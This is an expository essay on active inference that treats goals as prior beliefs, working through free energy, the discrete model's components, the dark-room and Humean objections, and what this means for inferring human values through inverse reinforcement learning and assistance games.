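# Preferences as prior beliefs: active inference and the problem of inferring what people value

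## Beliefs, rewards and the active-inference agent

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, developed mainly by Karl Friston, of how agents perceive and act. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) traces the theory's roots to Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is unconscious inference about the causes of sensations. Most formal theories of choice give an agent beliefs about how the world is and a separate measure of how good each outcome would be. Active inference drops the separate measure and represents the agent's goals as expectations about what it will observe. The agent then acts so that its observations match those expectations.

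A person steps outside on a winter morning, shivers, and goes back in for a coat. On the more familiar account, the person fetches the coat because warmth is worth more to them than the effort of getting it. On the active-inference account, the person expects to be at a comfortable temperature but feels cold. This account explains fetching the coat as a way to close the gap between the expected and felt temperatures, without calling anything a reward.

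Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, claim that organisms act to fulfil prior expectations, meaning expectations held before the current evidence comes in. These expectations encode the value that evolution has given to states such as having access to food. Bodily needs can be translated fairly directly into prior beliefs. Physiologists describe the body as holding temperature or blood oxygen near a set point, the way a thermostat holds a room. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* treats the set point as the mean of a prior belief about the state the body should be in, and the range compatible with life as the variance of that belief.

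In *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander discussed a case much like the coat example and objected to the word "predict". Someone who walks out into Antarctica predicts being miserably cold, in any ordinary sense of the word. Alexander thought control theorists were describing the same underlying system when they spoke of "set points", and that their term was clearer. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, makes a similar complaint about a lizard that moves to warm spots when it feels cold. One can write down a learning algorithm with a reward for warmth, or call the lizard's constant body temperature an implicit prediction that it acts to fulfil. Byrnes finds that the second description adds confusion and no benefit. Both critics allow that the two descriptions can cover the same behavior. Whether the choice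 between them matters is harder to settle and requires a formal treatment.

### The standard decision model

The reward description has a standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Usually a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

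Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents on such problems. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, take their definition from the textbook by Sutton and Barto. Sutton and Barto base the field on what they call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical signal.

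In a plain Markov decision process, the agent observes the state directly, which real agents can rarely do. The person on the doorstep can feel a chill and see the street, but cannot directly observe their core body temperature or the weather for the rest of the day. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has to work from a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, which it updates as observations arrive.

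Active inference starts from this model but removes the reward. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) define the agent's environment by its states, observations, actions and the two sets of probabilities, and note in a footnote that the standard definition also includes a reward. They omit it because a probability distribution over goal states or goal observations replaces it. They add that one can easily restore the reward by treating it as another observation, and several applied papers do so.

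Mazzaglia and colleagues also point out that in reinforcement learning the reward is part of the environment, so each environment has to supply its own signal, while an active-inference agent carries its preferences from one environment to the next. The difference is partly a matter of convention, since a designer can write a different reward function for every agent. But treating preferences as part of the agent suits the problem of human values well, because two people in the same environment may want different things.

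### Surprise and free energy

Torresan and colleagues separate the generative process from the generative model. The process is the environment itself, which produces the observations. The model is the agent's own probability model of how hidden states change and give rise to observations, and it can be wrong. For a single moment it is a joint distribution over an observation $o$ and a hidden state $s$:

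$$P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The factor $P(s)$ is the prior, and $P(o \mid s)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the state is $s$.

The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, $-\log P(o)$, and does not depend on what the agent feels. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6.

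To find $P(o)$ the agent would have to add up $P(o,s)$ over every hidden state that could lie behind the observation. With two states that is trivial. With twenty yes-or-no features there are over a million states, and a plan that runs over several time steps multiplies them again. So the agent computes an upper bound on surprise instead, and the bound uses a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

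$$D_{KL}[Q \,\|\, P] = \sum_s Q(s) \log \frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $Q$ and $P$ can change its value, so it is only loosely a distance.

Now let $Q(s)$ be the agent's working belief about the hidden state. Variational free energy is

$$F = \sum_s Q(s) \log \frac{Q(s)}{P(o,s)} = D_{KL}[Q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o)] - \log P(o)$$

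The second form follows from the first by substituting $P(s \mid o)P(o)$ for the joint probability $P(o,s)$ and taking $P(o)$, which does not depend on $s$, out of the sum. The agent can compute the first form because it contains only the agent's own belief and model. The second form shows that free energy equals surprise plus the divergence between the agent's belief and the posterior $P(s \mid o)$, the belief that Bayes' rule would prescribe after the observation. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never below surprise. If the agent adjusts $Q$ until $F$ stops falling, and nothing restricts the form of $Q$, it reaches the posterior without having to compute $P(o)$.

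In an example with invented numbers, our person begins with a probability of 0.2 that it is cold outside and 0.8 that it is mild. Before going out, the person looks through the window and sees a passer-by in a woolly hat. In the person's model, the probability of seeing a hat is 0.8 on a cold day and 0.1 on a mild one. The joint probabilities are 0.16 for cold-and-hat and 0.08 for mild-and-hat, which add up to $P(o) = 0.24$, a surprise of 1.43. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of cold is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. The free energy for four candidate beliefs is as follows.

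| Belief that it is cold | Divergence from the posterior | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior, unrevised) | 0.46 | 1.43 | 1.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 0.67 (the posterior) | 0.00 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 (an overreaction) | 0.15 | 1.43 | 1.58 |

In this theory, perception is the search for the belief in the third row. Free energy can also be written as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability that the belief gives to what the person saw. A belief therefore has lower free energy when it stays close to the prior and explains the hat well. At the posterior, complexity is 0.51 and accuracy is −0.92, which again gives 1.43.

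Changing beliefs cannot bring the figure below 1.43, because the values in the surprise column stay the same. Only a different observation could do that, and the agent can seek one by acting. Pezzulo and colleagues write that an organism can reduce the discrepancy between sensations and predictions by changing the predictions or by acting to sample the sensations it predicted.

Suppose the person's model predicts skin temperature with a normal distribution that has a mean of 33°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. A reading of 30°C is then 4.5 units more surprising than a reading of 33°C (the squared deviation divided by twice the variance), and the person can remove that extra surprise by putting on a coat. If the standard deviation is 3°C, the same reading is only half a unit more surprising, and the person may not put on a coat. A narrower expectation therefore corresponds to what we would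 ordinarily call a stronger desire.

This account is incomplete, because the person could also lower the surprise by coming to expect 30°C, and would then stand in the cold with nothing left to correct. Expectations can serve as goals only if something keeps them from changing to match what the person observes.

### The parts of a discrete model

Much recent work uses a version of the theory with finitely many states and observations and discrete time steps. Smith, Friston and Whyte (2022), in *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data*, note how popular this POMDP version has become for modeling cognition. Its components are conventionally labeled with letters, and *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) lists the usual ones. The coat example illustrates them, again with invented numbers. The person's body is either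 warm or chilled, and the person feels either comfortable or shivery.

| Component | What it contains | In the coat case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | A warm body feels comfortable with probability 0.9, a chilled one with probability 0.1 |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | A coat warms a chilled body with probability 0.8 and keeps a warm one warm; without it nothing changes |
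| C | The preferred distribution over future observations | Comfortable 0.95, shivery 0.05 |
| D | Beliefs about the state at the start | Chilled with probability 0.9 |

From A, B and D the person can forecast what each action would lead to. With the coat, the probability of being warm at the next step is 0.82 and that of feeling comfortable about 0.76. Without it, the probability of feeling comfortable is 0.18. C takes no part in these forecasts. It is what the person compares them with. The divergence of the forecast from the preferred distribution is 0.21 with the coat and 1.99 without, so the coat wins. (The full score for ranking plans, expected free energy, also credits a plan for what the agent would learn from it.)

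The preferred distribution, also written as $\tilde{P}(o)$ in this literature, can have a separate vector for each kind of observation, such as temperature or hunger. As *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) defines it, C is close to a reward, because the agent seeks observations with a higher prior probability and these count as more rewarding. The same list of components includes a prior over policies, which can favor some courses of action out of habit. Someone may therefore reach for the coat every morning mostly out of habit rather than because of C, and an observer inferring preferences from behavior has to allow for that.

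A, B and D each have a counterpart in the generative process, so experience can show the agent that it misjudged, for example, how well coats work. C has no counterpart in the process that Torresan and colleagues define, so nothing there could make it true or false. They add that someone generally has to specify C in advance, though a few schemes let agents learn it. *pymdp* (2022), a software library for building such agents, requires the user to supply A and B but not C. If the user leaves C out, every observation gets the same probability by default, and the agent has no reason to prefer comfort to shivering.

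Alexander's Antarctic traveler seems less odd on this account. The traveler can, without contradiction, hold two distributions over the same sensations, a forecast in which cold is likely and a C in which warmth is likely. I think the discrete model escapes Alexander's objection because its C doesn't behave much like a prediction.

### The free-energy principle and active inference

The theory of agents described so far is often presented with a much broader claim, the free-energy principle. *Active inference goes to school* (2024) applies this principle to any self-organizing system that persists through time and has a boundary separating it from its environment. By definition, such a system must mostly occupy a limited set of states that are probable for its kind, as a human body is mostly at about 37°C. Active inference tries to explain, more narrowly, how agents stay within those bounds.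 *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* builds an active-inference agent by specifying a probability model of the agent's observations and then letting the agent minimize free energy under that model.

Byrnes calls the free energy principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that Friston agrees. Anything it implies already follows from the premise that a thing keeps its body intact and its internal conditions steady, which is true of bacteria as well as people. Byrnes contrasts the principle with the hypothesis that the human cortex and thalamus process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference, which could be true or false.

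The principle alone is of little use for studying human values. It implies that people tend to stay in the states typical of living people, but not whether a particular person would rather have a coat or a warmer house. A specific model, with its A, B, C and D filled in, does predict what someone will choose, and those predictions can be wrong. A researcher can also fit such a model to a person's choices while rejecting the principle altogether.

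### Finding out what someone wants

The standard decision model computes behavior from a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead infers the reward function from behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote Ng and Russell's (2000) definition of the task, which is to determine the reward function that an actor is optimizing, given measurements of the actor's behavior over time. The observer has to assume something about how reward leads to action. In the simplest case the actor behaves optimally; in later versions the actor makes mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones. Even when the actor behaves optimally, more than one reward function usually fits the behavior. The coat is the best choice for someone who loves warmth, for someone who wants to look smart, and trivially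 for someone whose reward is always zero. Early algorithms computed the whole set of reward functions that fit the observations and then used a rule of thumb to pick one.

In an assistance game, the observer also acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward is. The robot begins with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and learns from what the person does. A robot that watches someone make coffee each morning should learn to help with the coffee, not to want coffee itself. The person has a reason to teach, since a better-informed robot brings more reward to both. Making coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot passively watches teaches it little, so the person may do better to go slowly and point out where the spare beans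 are.

In both frameworks the unknown is a reward function. In active inference, a person instead has a preferred distribution, C, along with ordinary beliefs and perhaps some habits, all expressed as probabilities. This might make it easier to find out what people value, because an observer could use the same statistical tools for a person's goals as for their beliefs. It might also make it harder, because the observer must now work out which of the person's expectations are forecasts and which are goals. Or C may be a reward function in another notation, in which case the old difficulties remain unchanged.

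## Goals as predictions the agent will not revise

The shivering person on the doorstep can end the surprise by fetching a coat or by coming to expect the cold. The first version of active inference rules out the second option by giving the agent some predictions it will not revise. Such a prediction works as a goal because only a change in the world can remove the error. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, give a full stomach and a body temperature of around 37°C as typical examples, and note that these predictions are also called "optimistic priors" or "stubborn predictions".

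The discrete model described above keeps the agent's goals in C, separate from its forecasts. This earlier version has no C and uses a single model for both what the agent expects to happen and what it is trying to bring about. Most of the objections below stem from this.

### From prediction to movement

Suppose someone is about to raise an arm that hangs at their side. On the active-inference account, the brain sends a prediction of how the raised arm will feel, whereas on a more familiar account it works out a command and sends that to the muscles. The prediction concerns proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body, which relies partly on stretch sensors in the muscles.

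1. The brain predicts the proprioceptive signals that a raised arm would produce.
2. The arm is still hanging, so the sensors send different signals. The difference is a prediction error.
3. Reflex circuits in the spinal cord respond to the error by contracting muscles, much as a tap below the kneecap stretches a muscle and makes the leg kick.
4. As the arm rises, the signals approach the prediction and the error shrinks to nothing.

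The brain does not need to represent the action itself. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009), the agent's model does not represent action. It produces predictions, and the agent acts to reduce the remaining sensory error.

At the second step, though, the brain could also remove the error by conceding that the arm is hanging. Precision, the inverse of variance, decides how far it concedes. Let $m$ be the predicted angle of the arm and $o$ the sensed angle, with precisions $\pi_m$ and $\pi_o$. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule puts the agent's belief at a weighted average:

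$$\mu = \frac{\pi_m\, m + \pi_o\, o}{\pi_m + \pi_o}$$

Say the prediction is 90° and the sensed angle is 0°.

| Precision of the prediction, relative to the senses | Belief about the arm's angle | Error left for the reflexes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as high | 81° | 81° |
| Equal | 45° | 45° |
| One ninth | 9° | 9° |

In the bottom row, perception has absorbed nearly all of the mismatch, and what is left may be too little to lift the arm's weight. In the top row, a large mismatch is left for the reflexes to correct, but the agent also believes its arm is almost up while it is still hanging. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, credits Wolfgang Schwartz with noticing that if what we perceive is the brain's best current prediction, then an agent of this kind acts because it hallucinates having reached its goal. Klein calls that absurd. The hallucination would last a fraction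 of a second for an arm movement, but all day for a goal that takes a day to reach.

The formula does not change $m$. An agent that learns will also adjust $m$, because each time the arm stays down is evidence that it tends to stay down. A fixed prediction therefore has to withstand both current evidence and slower learning.

### The mountain car

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel tested the idea on a standard problem from reinforcement learning. A car has to park high on a hillside, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up. It has to reverse up the opposite slope first and use the momentum from the descent.

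The modelers first chose where the car should end up, expressed as a probability distribution concentrated on the parking place. They then built a training environment with extra forces that depended on the car's position and speed, and tuned those forces until a car left to itself would settle at the parking place. An untrained agent went through 16 trials in this environment, unable to act. In each trial, a random push knocked the car away and the forces carried it back. The agent estimated the forces from what it sensed, and by the end its estimates roughly matched the true values, so it had in effect learned to expect to be carried to the parking place at the top of the hill.

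For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the helpful forces, switched action on and switched learning off. The agent still expected to move as it had in training, and it acted to make its movement match that expectation. The car backed away from its goal, gathered momentum, climbed the hill, and then kept applying a small force to avoid sliding back down. An unexpected push, like a strong wind, had very little effect on its path. The agent did not perceive the push because its action had already cancelled it.

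Friston and colleagues then lowered the precision of what the agent had learned. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. With lower precision it only moved back and forth at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it did nothing to counter gravity. They compare this to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine may encode the precision of prior expectations.

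The simulation is good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal by a roundabout route without computing a value for each state, but much weaker evidence that goals need no separate source. The modelers chose the parking place and, by tuning the training forces, solved the problem of how to get there before the agent had sensed anything. Friston and colleagues say that the desired distribution encodes an implicit cost function. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* reports that a later agent finds the parking place almost immediately "when supplied with a cost-function".

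The prediction stayed fixed because the modelers had turned learning off. With learning on, every slide down the hill would have been evidence that cars no longer end up at the top. The experiment does not address how an agent could keep learning about hills without unlearning its goal.

In the same paper, another agent expects to move along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic looping path. Nothing in its environment moves this way, and without action or outside forces everything there comes to rest. The agent still traces the path because its expectation is very precise, with a standard deviation of only 0.00034. The path does not benefit the agent, which will pursue whatever it predicts precisely enough. An agent that had undergone the same training in a famine, and then stopped learning, would act to keep itself hungry.

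Friston and colleagues attribute animals' expectations of states in which they can live to natural selection, and the rest of their expectations to teaching. They also describe rewards as "just sensory states that are visited frequently". This is hard to accept as an account of human values, because a commuter can sit in the same traffic jam every morning without valuing it.

### The dark room

The best-known objection to this version concerns an agent whose only aim is to reduce surprise. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) raise it against predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the mind's basic task is to minimize errors in predicting its own input.

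1. An agent does whatever minimizes its prediction error.
2. In a dark, silent, empty room the senses receive a constant signal, which the agent can predict almost perfectly.
3. So prediction error is lower in the room than almost anywhere else.
4. So the agent should find such a room and stay there.
5. People and other animals do not do this, and find long confinement of this kind unbearable.
6. So the first premise is false, or leaves something out.

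Hunger seems to explain why an agent would leave a dark room. The mountain-car paper argues similarly that retreating to a dark room is a nice description of going to bed, but that the sleeper will eventually meet surprising states such as dehydration. Sun and Firestone reply with a point of Klein's. Someone lying in the dark could predict the course of their hunger very well, since they will get hungrier and hungrier and then die, so predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it.

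Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) instead dispute the step from the second premise to the third. Their paper, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, is an imagined conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Friston, distinguishes the entropy of the sensory signals, $H(s)$, which measures how much they vary, from their average surprise under the agent's own model, $H(s \mid m)$. The dark room makes only $H(s)$ small.

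Suppose a person's ordinary life consists of eight equally frequent scenes. The person's model gives the dark room a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest evenly among the eight scenes. In ordinary life, the entropy of the signals and their average surprise are both about 2.08. In the room, the signal never changes, so its entropy is 0, but each moment of darkness has a surprise of 6.91. The person therefore reduces surprise by leaving. A different model gives a different result, and Friston, Thornton and Clark point out that some animals have evolved to live in caves.

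This blocks the inference as long as the person's model keeps the figure of 0.001. Someone who learned from a month in the room would raise it, and the room would become the least surprising place they knew. The reply therefore depends on a fixed prediction about oneself, such as "I do not linger in dark rooms", which raises the question of whether such predictions explain anything.

Thornton, the information theorist in the dialogue, doubts this. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in a corner of the picture. The first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. The second treats blobs as normal and does nothing. The third has a model that favors checkered textures, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant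 on the pitch and flees. Because all four minimize surprise, the differences in their behavior must come from their particular models. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. Clark, the philosopher, objects that this assumes a niche and a period over which to average, and the three do not reach agreement.

Sun and Firestone compare this worry to Noam Chomsky's objection to B. F. Skinner's behaviorism. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behavior, and said that people who talk to themselves when alone are reinforcing themselves. Chomsky replied that such an explanation is either false or so flexible that it would fit anything. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in explaining behavior by self-prediction. On this view, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and we give to charity because we predict that we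 will do good deeds.

The charge is fair when the only evidence for the prediction is the behavior it is meant to explain. It is less fair for body temperature, because physiologists can identify the set point and observe the body maintaining it without using behavior such as going indoors as evidence. Nobody has done anything comparable for dancing, and the values a helper would most need to know about are more like dancing than body temperature.

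#### Curiosity

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that an agent has to minimize error over the long run. Leaving the room raises the error for a while, but what the agent learns outside lets it predict better later. They formalize this with expected free energy, which gives credit for learning, and argue that such models make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements.

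Curiosity alone does not keep an agent out of the dark room permanently. As the agent learns its surroundings, it has less and less left to learn outside, while the room's constant signal remains as attractive as before. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that agents avoid dark rooms because of prior beliefs, such as an innate aversion to dehydration, and that the drive to explore needs a separate explanation.

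People also learn very little from much of what they do outside the room. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoaster rides or poetry in detail, and say that the free-energy principle is a framework, not a testable hypothesis. In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone give the examples of replaying a favorite song and a terminally ill patient taking a long-planned trip. They also ask how long the long run is, since the best thing to do could differ depending on whether it means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species.

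#### Optimism

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend fixed predictions. A body must keep expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, because that expectation drives it to look for food. Optimism also extends beyond bodily needs. In the placebo effect, a confident expectation of relief changes responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the size of the effect varies when experimenters manipulate people's confidence. Agents that expect too much are soon disappointed and lower the precision of their later expectations, so optimism has to remain realistic.

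The placebo findings are stronger evidence here than the argument from famine, because the experimenters changed the expectation separately from its effect. But the findings concern pain relief, which is very different from a person's choice of friends or career.

Sun and Firestone respond with a more comfortable room, the Homeostatic Room, which has a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body requires. Every bodily prediction comes true there, but most people would still want to leave. A defender can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone ask what makes these optimistic. One person's optimistic prediction is a feast with friends, while an ascetic's is a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone argue that we must already know what each person wants to sort predictions into optimistic and pessimistic.

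A defender could drop the word "optimistic" and say only that some predictions are precise and others are not. Sun and Firestone give a counterexample to that too. Someone going out for the evening confidently predicts, from experience, that they will drink too much. To prevent this, they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If confident predictions drove action, this one would make the person drink more, and friends who had heard it would help make it come true.

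Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer this with their view that precise proprioceptive predictions are specially placed to engage the body. A forecast of a stock-market crash includes no prediction about one's own limbs, so it doesn't lead anyone to cause a crash. Drinking does involve moving one's own arm, so the theory would have to add that the forecast of a drunken evening never becomes a precise prediction of lifting the glass, while the plan to take less cash does become a precise prediction of leaving banknotes at home. The natural explanation seems to be that the person wants to take less cash and doesn't want the drunken evening, but the theory was meant to do without that explanation.

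### Resisting evidence and yielding to it

The dark room problem is about whether fixed predictions can get an agent moving. Klein's later argument, in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), is about what happens when the agent's goals ought to change. Junker and colleagues explain it with the example of a thirsty agent. To make the agent drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist evidence, because otherwise the agent could remove the error by no longer predicting that it will drink. If the agent then learns that the water is contaminated, it ought to revise the prediction, but it can't because the prediction resists evidence.

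Adjusting the precision does not help. Suppose the agent bases its prediction on 100 thirsty occasions and drank on 99 of them. After 100 more thirsty occasions in a desert without water, the estimate falls from 0.99 to about 0.50, so the goal weakens just when the agent most needs it. If the prediction is instead weighted as if it came from 10,000 occasions, the same spell in the desert lowers it only to 0.98. But 100 occasions of refusing contaminated water also lower it only to 0.98, and the agent is under pressure to drink the whole time. A single precision cannot account for the agent's different reasons for not drinking in the two cases.

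One can write exceptions into the prediction, as in "when I am thirsty, I drink water, unless it is contaminated". Sun and Firestone add religious fasts and hunger strikes. Nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, so the agent must learn these exceptions by revising a prediction that was supposed to be unrevisable. A long enough list of exceptions would also describe what people do without explaining it. Klein's alternative is the ordinary belief-and-desire account, in which the agent learns that the water is bad, comes to prefer bottled drinks, and leaves its other beliefs unchanged.

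A better defense than adding clauses would be to give the agent a fixed prediction about the end, such as being healthy and hydrated, and ordinary revisable beliefs about the means. The notice on the tap then changes only the belief that this water leads to health, and the fixed prediction becomes a reason not to drink it. This handles contaminated water without a list of exceptions. It is less able to explain the hunger striker, who still believes that food leads to health but has put another end first.

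#### Clark's answer

Clark tries to remove the dilemma by making firmness a matter of degree. According to Junker and colleagues, his *Beyond Desire?* (2020) treats desires as counterfactual predictions of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. The agent predicts being in the desired state. This produces an error, which the agent removes by acting. How strongly a desire moves the agent depends on how precise the prediction is relative to others. Since precision can rise and fall, no prediction has to be unrevisable.

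Van de Cruys and colleagues, including Clark, explain where the precision comes from. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Habits gain it through repetition, and people adopt other goals from parents or peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations have temporarily acquired more precision than the body's signals. If a child who sees herself as a math whiz finds out that she is not that good at math, she revises the expectation, which turns from a goal into a belief.

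Clark's account can accommodate the hunger striker, the counterexample that defeated the defense by ends and means. But it explains the case only if precision can be determined without looking at which expectation wins, because otherwise "higher precision" just means "stronger motive".

Contaminated water is a harder case for Clark than it seems. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, whether an expectation behaves as a goal depends crucially on the agent's confidence that its actions can attain the expected state. But the agent can drink contaminated water as easily as clean water, so its confidence that it could do so has not changed. The account therefore has to appeal to another expectation, about health, and then relies on the defense by ends and means.

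The reverse case is just as hard to explain. A patient with little chance of recovery may want to recover more than anything else, but if precision measures both confidence and motivation, the patient's low confidence should make the desire weak. Another child who learns that she is not good at math may study harder. The account can describe both children by assigning them different precisions, but it gives no rule for predicting which one will give up.

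The word "counterfactual" does not separate goals from other predictions either. "If I go out tonight, I will drink too much" is a confident counterfactual prediction. The same person also predicts that they will stay sober if they leave their cash at home, and that prediction is counterfactual too. To choose between these futures, the person needs a standard other than how confidently they predict each one.

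Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, also raises a problem about speed. On standard versions of the theory, only the error travels up to the higher levels of the brain. Someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant has to correct a model that is badly wrong. If the error signal only registers a mismatch, the brain has to try one guess after another, learning each time only that the guess was wrong. If the signal is rich enough to specify the elephant, the brain might as well have sent the image itself. Klein accepts that sending only errors can be worthwhile in particular systems, such as motor control, but argues that reaching the right answer eventually is not fast enough when a lion is approaching.

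The defense by ends and means holds up best against these objections, at least where the end stays the same. It requires an agent that compares its forecasts with a separately stored goal, as the discrete model does with C. The mountain car could not do this because its model did not represent action. Junker and colleagues date the first model of this kind to 2015 and argue that it contains desires after all.

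## Goals as a preferred distribution of observations

In 2015 Friston and several colleagues proposed that an agent rank its plans by their expected free energy, where lower is better. This score compares the forecast under each plan with the preferred distribution $\tilde{P}(o)$, so the thirsty agent in the desert can expect to stay thirsty and still prefer to drink.

A plan also scores higher the more the agent would learn from it. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, illustrate the need for this with an owl hunting a field mouse. An owl that knows where the mouse is can fly straight at it. An owl that doesn't know should first fly to a vantage point overhead, even though there is no food there. The best move depends on what the owl believes about the mouse, so the value of each location isn't enough to determine where it should fly. The standard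 decision model can handle this by treating the owl's belief as the state, but Friston and colleagues point out that the calculation can become intractable.

### One score, written two ways

Write $\pi$ for a plan, meaning a sequence of actions (this literature usually calls it a policy). For a single future time step, $Q(s \mid \pi)$ is the agent's belief about the hidden state the plan would lead to, and $P(o \mid s)$ is the likelihood from the A component. Together they give the forecast $Q(o \mid \pi)$. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, define expected free energy as

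$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\log Q(o \mid \pi) - \log \tilde{P}(o) - \log P(o \mid s)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over every pair of observation and state, weighted by how probable the agent thinks the pair is under the plan. The average is needed because the agent has not yet made the observation. Taking the three logarithms one at a time gives

$$G(\pi) = -\sum_o Q(o \mid \pi)\log \tilde{P}(o) \;-\; H[Q(o \mid \pi)] \;+\; \sum_s Q(s \mid \pi)\,H[P(o \mid s)]$$

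where $H$ is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution under itself. The sum containing $\tilde{P}$ is the average surprise of the forecast observations under the preferred distribution. The entropy after it measures how unsure the agent is about what it will observe. The last sum measures how unsure it would still be if someone told it the hidden state.

Subtract that last quantity from the entropy of the forecast, and what remains is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the state. By Bayes' rule, $P(o \mid s)/Q(o \mid \pi)$ equals $Q(s \mid o,\pi)/Q(s \mid \pi)$, so this remainder is also the average divergence between the agent's belief after the observation and its belief before. In other words, it is how much the agent expects to learn about the state:

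$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[\log \tilde{P}(o)]}_{\text{goal term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\,D_{KL}[Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)]}_{\text{information term}}$$

Pairing the entropy of the forecast with the sum containing $\tilde{P}$ instead gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o)]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,H[P(o \mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

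Both forms rearrange the same three quantities, so they always give the same result. Risk is the distance between what the agent forecasts and what it prefers. The earlier coat example used only this part. Ambiguity is high where observations provide little information about the state. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the example of reducing ambiguity by switching on a light in the dark.

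The equality holds only when the preferred distribution is over observations. Some models put the preferences over hidden states instead, and the same work shows that risk plus ambiguity is then only an upper bound on the form with goal and information terms. The choice also changes what the agent tries to achieve. A drug that stopped the shivering without warming the body would satisfy someone whose preferences are over feelings, but not someone whose preferences are over body temperature.

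For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the scores for each step. If the agent is still learning how its world works, a plan also gets credit, usually called novelty, for what it would teach the agent about A or B. The agent picks plans with probability proportional to $\pi_0(\pi)\exp[-\gamma G(\pi)]$, where $\pi_0$ is its habit prior and $\gamma$ is choice precision. With a very high $\gamma$, it almost always picks the plan with the lowest score.

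### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, each with a good or a bad outcome. Lever A gives the good outcome with probability 0.7, and the agent learns nothing from it. Lever B gives the good outcome with probability 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which of two equally likely hidden states holds, so the agent forecasts a good outcome from B with probability 0.6. The agent also learns something about the hidden state from B's outcome. The table shows the scores of both levers for an agent with a mild preference, $\tilde{P}(\text{good}) = 0.8$, and for one with a sharper preference, $\tilde{P}(\text{good}) = 0.95$.

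| | A, mild | B, mild | A, sharp | B, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal term | 0.639 | 0.778 | 0.935 | 1.229 |
| Information gain (subtracted) | 0 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| **Expected free energy** | **0.639** | **0.573** | **0.935** | **1.024** |
| Risk | 0.028 | 0.105 | 0.324 | 0.556 |
| Ambiguity (added) | 0.611 | 0.468 | 0.611 | 0.468 |

The agent with the mild preference pulls lever B, and the one with the sharp preference pulls lever A. Both hold the same beliefs about the levers and rank the good outcome above the bad one, so asking them which outcome they prefer would not reveal which lever either will pull.

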